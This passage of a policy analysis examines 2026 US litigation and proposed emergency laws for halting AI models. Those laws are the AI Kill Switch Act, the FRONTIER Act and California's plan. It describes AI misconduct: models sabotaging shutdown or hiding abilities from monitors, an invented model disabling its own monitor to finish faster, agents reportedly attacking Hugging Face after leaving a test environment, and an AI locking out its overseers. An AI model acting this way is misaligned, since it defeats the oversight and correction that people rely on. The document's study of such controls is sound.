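In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts, although it expected the company to suffer some irreparable harm. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the burden of making the military keep an unwanted supplier during a conflict. The court also agreed to hear the case quickly. The trade site MeriTalk reported that the ruling left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

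In September the court upheld the exclusion in a full opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt whether Claude would do what it needed, because Anthropic's restrictions had stopped the model from carrying out some government requests. It rejected the complaint about the hearing because the Pentagon had promptly explained its decision and then let Anthropic contest it. The statute at issue allows officials to delay notice when an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action. The court also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

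The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The law at issue in California concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one at issue in Washington refers to "any person". The majority concluded that the Washington law covers a supplier with no hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that openly negotiated contract terms could now make a company a security risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for favouring a dictionary over Congress's own account of the threats it had in mind.

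The courts also disagreed about the facts. The government cited refused requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty of depending on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a fair reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't justify telling contractors to stop using Claude in unrelated work.

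Anthropic's petition for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion under the Washington law stands and Lin's judgment blocks the other measures.

Neither outcome is a very good guide to how a court would treat a safety order. The government has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to stop a company from selling to everyone else, so the D.C. Circuit might defer less to the government on a ban on releasing a model. Lin's judgment depended on unusually clear evidence of retaliation, which a careful safety regulator would not produce.

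### Is blocking a model a prior restraint?

A developer could also argue that an order against a release is a *prior restraint*, meaning that the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional, so the government has to justify them. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers 15 days after the government first went to court.

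The First Amendment argument is easiest to make for open-weight models, because releasing one means publishing a file. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. For hosted models, the argument depends more on what the model writes. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) argues that the Constitution protects much of this output, partly because users have their own rights to receive information and to use AI for their own speech.

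One reply is that a model's outputs and weights are not anyone's speech. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a model's text does not communicate the ideas of its developer or its user. Alan Rozenshtein made a related argument about weights in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Models* (2024). People read source code to learn what a programmer thinks, but hardly anyone reads the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights for that purpose.

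The government can also accept that a model involves speech and argue that it is regulating what the model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. The government could use the same reasoning to defend an order against a model that writes working attack code. This seems to be its strongest argument, because a court would not have to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. The argument would not protect an order that blocked a model for its political answers.

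A grave danger might justify even a true prior restraint. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar information. An order against an AI model could lose its justification in the same way if a rival developer released an equally capable model.

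If courts treated models as speech, a licensing system would need strict deadlines. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, required censors to decide within a short, fixed period and courts to rule promptly. The American arrangement that delayed GPT-5.6 had no legal deadline.

The First Amendment dispute in the Pentagon litigation concerned Anthropic's criticism of the government, so the case does not settle whether the Constitution protects Claude's answers.

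### Orders that no court reviews

An urgent order can end before a judge rules on it, as happened in Legion LegalTech's challenge to the June order. American courts generally decide only live disputes. They make an exception for short orders that the government could repeat against the same party, which allowed the Supreme Court to rule in *SEC v. Sloan* after trading had resumed. They may also continue a case if the government has voluntarily stopped the challenged action but could easily resume it. Legion might have used either argument, since the Commerce Department had kept the option of reimposing its controls. But a small company has little reason to pay lawyers for a ruling on an order that no longer affects it.

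The company may also prefer to negotiate. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March but did not sue the Commerce Department in June, perhaps because a lawsuit would have taken longer. If it had sued on 12 June and a court had moved as fast as Lin did, an injunction would have come on 29 June and, with the same seven-day delay, taken effect on 6 July. Anthropic negotiated instead, and Fable 5 was back online on 1 July.

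A lawsuit made more sense in March, when Hegseth had called his decision "final" and a technical fix could not have settled the dispute. A developer may also hesitate to sue officials whose goodwill it might need for its next release. OpenAI had no order to challenge in court, because it delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Each choice is sensible for the company, but together they let officials keep using a power whose legal limits nobody has tested.

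### Does the fear of losing make regulators slow?

A regulator that expects a lawsuit has reason to gather more evidence and hear the company before acting. In the earlier AI Act example, hearing the developer first lengthened the process from eight days to 24. The European Commission's long gap in ordering interim measures after IMS Health suggests that one defeat can discourage an authority for years.

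But the threat of a lawsuit did little to slow American officials in 2026. The Commerce Department issued its June order within about a day, on doubtful legal grounds, less than three months after Lin had blocked most of the Pentagon's measures. The departments and laws were different, so this is weak evidence about deterrence, but it does show that court review need not prevent a fast order.

There is better evidence that judicial review keeps officials honest. The Pentagon had to give Judge Lin its reasons, and its main technical claim did not hold up. Officials who expect a judge to ask how a company could switch off an installed model have an incentive to ask an engineer first. They can do that by phone, and writing down the danger, the evidence and the milder options need not take much longer.

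Judicial review protects a company less if judges accept almost any claim about national security. In its rehearing petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complains that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

Even a quick injunction comes after some damage is done. Lin issued hers 27 days after the public announcements. By August, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's measures, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

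## Proposed emergency powers written for AI

The AI Kill Switch Act, the best-known American proposal for an AI emergency power, would probably not let officials hold back the model in the hospital case, because it allows an order only after an incident. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government act against an impending catastrophe, even if nobody outside the company has used the model. Neither bill was law by early December 2026.

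### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. In their announcement, they complained that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

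The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover an AI system only if it meets three conditions. The computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, the company offers it to third parties through a hosted service or something similar, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A developer that only publishes weights for download may therefore fall outside the law. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

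Covered companies would need the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, or suspend a particular account or pattern of use. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider also requiring milder controls, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

This is probably the most useful part of the bill, because in June Anthropic lacked the controls needed for a partial restriction. But the bill only requires the Secretary to consider the milder controls, and it does not require developers to test any of them.

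The government could issue an order without hearing the company first, though the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must comply as soon as practicable, keep the model's weights and records, and tell users how the order might affect them.

The company then has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused, so the company may not have a decision until a week after the order. The company can also challenge the order at the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for the order and no conditions for ending it, so the order is more open-ended than an English food inspector's three-day notice.

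A company that disobeys an order risks a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. At the maximum, that is $7.3 billion over a year, so a developer earning more than that from a model could still gain by disobeying. The Attorney General can also ask a court to enforce the order, which is probably the more effective threat.

### Two tests of the Kill Switch Act

An order requires a "covered incident" that "has occurred" outside red-teaming or other structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

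- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- the model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- the model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

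In the hospital case, a partner's security team finds a prompt that makes the model write attack code. The team is probably running a structured test, nobody has attacked a hospital, and the model has not resisted or deceived anyone. Homeland Security would therefore have no covered incident to base an order on, and general release would go ahead on day 10. After that, officials might be unable to act until an attack had killed ten people.

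In a second invented case, a developer plans to release a new model on day 10 and is already using it to maintain the company's own software. On day 0 the model switches off a program that monitors it, to finish a job faster. Nobody is hurt, but this is a covered incident because the model subverted a monitoring system during real work. If an employee told Homeland Security the next day, an order on day 2 could shut the model down eight days before its planned release.

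But the developer could argue that the law does not cover it yet. The bill covers a company only if it offers "such technology" to third parties and earns $500 million from it. If "such technology" means this particular model, an unreleased model cannot meet this test. If it means any covered AI system, the company's older models would be enough. The Secretary could settle the question by rule, since the bill allows changes to the definition of a covered company. It does not allow similar changes to the definition of an incident, so a rule could not help with the hospital case.

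Late reporting is another problem in the second case. The developer would have 15 days to report the incident, so without a tip from an employee, the government might not learn of it until five days after release.

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu presents the bill as an answer to the problems behind both the June order and the Hugging Face attack, but these gaps weaken that claim. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass by testing the model, and there is no public evidence that anyone had used it to cause harm, so officials probably could not have issued the June order under this law. OpenAI could also argue that its agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test, although the agents had left the controlled environment that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires.

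Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in the announcement that the bill lets the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm. The bill's text mentions credible risk only when describing the milder controls that developers might have to build, and the government could not order a company to use those controls until an incident had occurred. Letting the Secretary act when an incident "has occurred or is imminent" would largely fix this.

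### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is mostly about transparency and independent audits, but its July text also contains a detailed emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending, and the harm threshold is the same as in California's SB 53: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

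This power could apply to a model before its release. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than about 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever the company earns. An order can also be narrow and might only bar the developer from offering a model to particular groups or without a specified safeguard.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
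| What must be shown | An incident has occurred | A catastrophe is present or impending |
| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Court review | Within 60 days of the order | Generally only after a final order |
| Highest daily fine for disobedience | $20 million | $10 million |

In the hospital case, Commerce would have to rely on the danger to patients, because the $950 million of harm assumed earlier is just under the $1 billion threshold. That should be possible, since an attack on several hospitals could easily injure more than 50 people. If Commerce learned of the prompt on day 2 and gave the developer two days to reply, it could serve an order on day 5, five days before release.

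The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too imminent. Suppose Commerce serves such an order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, at which the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Commerce must rule within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest. The provisional order lapses by 15 April unless a final order has replaced it.

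A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with new findings based on current facts. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, which rules out the SEC's old practice of renewing ten-day suspensions for a year. Every order must also state what would end it, whereas Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order in June ran until further notice.

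Under the bill, an order blocking a model also covers modified versions of it and new models trained largely on its outputs, unless the order says otherwise. This is a good safeguard against developers who might retrain a blocked model slightly and rename it.

Court review is the weak point, because no court could suspend a provisional order before the final order is issued. A developer could therefore have no ordinary appeal for up to 45 days. There is an exception for claims that the emergency power or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. It seems to cover challenges to the law rather than to an official's motives, so a company that accused officials of retaliating against it, as Anthropic accused the Pentagon, might have to wait for the final order or for the provisional one to lapse.

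In return, developers would get protection from improvised orders. The bill makes its emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A court could block an order that used another law for this purpose. But the government could still give a different reason, such as the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, which Lutnick's letter cited and officials could call a separate concern.

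The bill also tries to get warnings to the government sooner. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent organisation to assess their risks continuously, including the risks of internal use. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to Commerce within 72 hours. If it took two days to confirm the hospital prompt and then used the full 72 hours, Commerce would hear on day 5, with barely enough time to act. No such organisation would work inside smaller developers, though the emergency power covers them too.

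### California's plan and Anthropic's alternative

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI bill that included a kill switch. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI agents, he ordered state officials to reconsider the idea (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November.

California's proposed emergency powers would let the state order an immediate shutdown of AI models in an emergency, according to the Governor. Companies would have to prepare shutdown procedures for their models and have those procedures verified. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and release. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The state worked with four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who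 studies legal systems for AI, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

*Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. That condition protects cooperative companies, but it could cause delay. A developer that promises a fix within a few weeks has not clearly refused, and Boeing made a similar promise about the 737 MAX. The final law should set a deadline after which a promise no longer counts as action.

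In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom dated 15 October, Anthropic proposed that the state need a judge's approval to pause an AI model. Independent evaluators would report serious risks to the state's attorney general. If the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, the state could ask a court for a pause, which could cover the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the letter, which Politico first reported. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill as part of a similar campaign in Washington.

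The proposal goes further than the Kill Switch Act by letting a court act before anyone gets hurt. It also suits Anthropic, which lost two models in June to an order that no judge had seen. Five days later, OpenAI wrote to Newsom supporting shutdown controls and auditors inside AI companies, but it did not back court orders to block risky models.

Anthropic also warned that a law that covered only shutdowns could give false comfort. It preferred narrower steps, such as stopping one AI agent or cutting off one customer. Those steps work well against a single misused account, but they would not be enough in the hospital case after general release, when anyone could try the prompt.

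### Agency first, court first, or waiting by default

These proposals follow two basic designs. Either an agency gives the order and a court may review it later, or a court decides before anything stops. A legislature could also make developers wait for a fixed period before every release, as American drug companies must wait 30 days before starting a clinical trial.

The table applies all three to the hospital case. It assumes that the authority hears of the prompt on day 2, that general release is due on day 10, and that a court application takes two days to prepare. The agency serves its order on day 5, as in the FRONTIER Act example.

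| | Agency orders first | Court decides first | Release waits 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction begins | Day 5 | Day 7 to day 21 | Day 0 |
| Measured against day 10 | 5 days to spare | 3 days to spare, or 11 days late | Release moves to day 30 |
| Most likely error | Stopping a safe model | Letting a dangerous model out | Delaying every safe model |
| Most likely abuse | Punishing a disliked company | Using litigation to gain time | Demanding favours for clearance |

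The two court dates come from real cases. Ireland's privacy regulator got a binding promise from X three days after it first went before a judge, and Anthropic waited 17 days for its injunction against the Pentagon. An American judge can grant a temporary restraining order sooner, sometimes on the same day. But the attorney general would need evidence a judge could understand quickly, and in June government officials disagreed with Anthropic about what a short technical report proved.

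Courts are likely to issue fewer overbroad orders. In June, a judge would have asked why the order covered Mythos 5 when the bypass concerned Fable 5. But a judge who is unsure may refuse an order that was needed, which can be much worse than issuing an overbroad one if the developer is about to publish a model's weights.

A fixed wait is the fastest design because nobody has to decide anything before it begins. It also treats every covered company alike, so an official cannot easily use it to single one out. But it charges every safe model for the danger of a few. Earlier, the invented developer and its customers lost $50 million for every two weeks of delay, so 30 days would cost about $107 million. Using the same formula as before, the wait is worthwhile only if the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds

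107 / (107 + 950) ≈ 10%.

Even that assumes testers always find the danger in time and the developer fixes it. Without a warning about a particular model, a 10% chance of a serious attack would be high.

This calculation probably overstates the cost, because a developer can plan for a wait it knows about. It can file while still preparing the launch, and no customer depends on the model yet. If planning cut the cost by four-fifths, to $21 million, the threshold would fall to about 2%. A fixed wait therefore makes most sense for a small group of models, such as those that have crossed a published capability threshold or whose weights the developer plans to release.

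For the remaining models, California could combine its own plan with Anthropic's. The state would order an immediate stop, but the order would lapse after three days unless the attorney general had applied to a court to extend it. English food inspectors already work this way. The danger stops while the judge reads the evidence, and an official acting out of spite has to defend the decision within days. The court would also need a deadline, or the order could last for months while the case waited.

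### Security, triggers, politics and competition

A control that can shut off an important AI model would be a tempting target for attackers. The CyberScoop article mentioned earlier compares the bill with the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip that gave the government a way to listen to protected calls. Someone who took over a shutdown system could cut off hospitals and banks from the model at once, without breaking into any of them.

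The Kill Switch Act requires the company to keep the controls and does not give the government a remote switch, so the comparison is partly misleading. Providers of hosted models can already cut off their customers, so the danger exists without the bill. Still, a legal duty to stop quickly could encourage companies to put a great deal of power in one place. Requiring two employees to approve a shutdown, and to confirm through a separate channel that the order is genuine, would delay it by minutes rather than days.

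A developer could comply with the Kill Switch Act on paper by installing a switch that the model itself can disable. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a similar scenario, in which an AI has changed its servers' passwords and locked out the people trying to stop it, though the article dismisses such scenarios as science fiction. Legislators could address this weakness by requiring regular drills and an independent check that the model cannot access the controls.

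Critics also object that it is unclear what would trigger the new powers. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, points out that California's "emergency" depends on judgment rather than measurement. It makes the same criticism of the SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined on 19 November and which would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

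Even the Kill Switch Act's longer definition has this problem. If an AI agent ignores an instruction while handling a company's payroll, it has arguably pursued an unintended goal in a "high-stakes context". That could give officials grounds to act against almost any widely used agent, although the order would have to be proportionate. The definition can therefore cover minor faults, yet it leaves out some serious ones, such as the hospital prompt.

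A precise list of triggers written in 2026 will miss dangers that appear in 2028. The FRONTIER Act offers a reasonable compromise. The Commerce Department can issue a provisional order without applying its published methods for assessing a risk, but it must apply any such methods before making the findings for a final order. Officials therefore have more freedom during the first 45 days than afterwards.

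The events of 2026 give good reason to fear political misuse. In March a judge found that the government was probably punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and in June the same administration took two of the company's models offline. A new law would give future officials clearer power to take similar actions. Supporters can reply that officials already use whatever laws they can find, and that a law written for AI can at least require reasons for an order and set an end date. This reply works better for the FRONTIER Act than for the Kill Switch Act, under which officials would have to report an order to Congress but could leave it in force indefinitely.

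Shutdown rules could also make American companies less competitive if customers prefer models that the US government cannot switch off. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the Kill Switch Act, counters that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects developers that can control their agents to release them sooner and to win more demanding customers. He is probably right about developers' own controls, since a bank would rather buy an agent that it can stop. But his argument does not show that customers want the government to be able to stop it too. A law would reassure them more if it limited when the government could use this power and kept an older model available.

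### Where the proposals stand

Lieu is about to become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before its current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That leaves little time, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and members would have to reintroduce any unfinished bill in the next one.

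Senator John Kennedy planned a separate kill-switch bill in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect that bill or two other AI bills to advance. The SAFE AI Act was still an outline in late November. The Bureau of AI reports that an updated FRONTIER Act would create an Office of AI Security and widen incident reporting, with penalties for near misses. If near misses included prompts like the one in the hospital case, the government would be much more likely to hear about them before release.

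California may act first. Its recommendations still need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January, but the governor-elect has said he will start working with the legislature that month to put them into effect.
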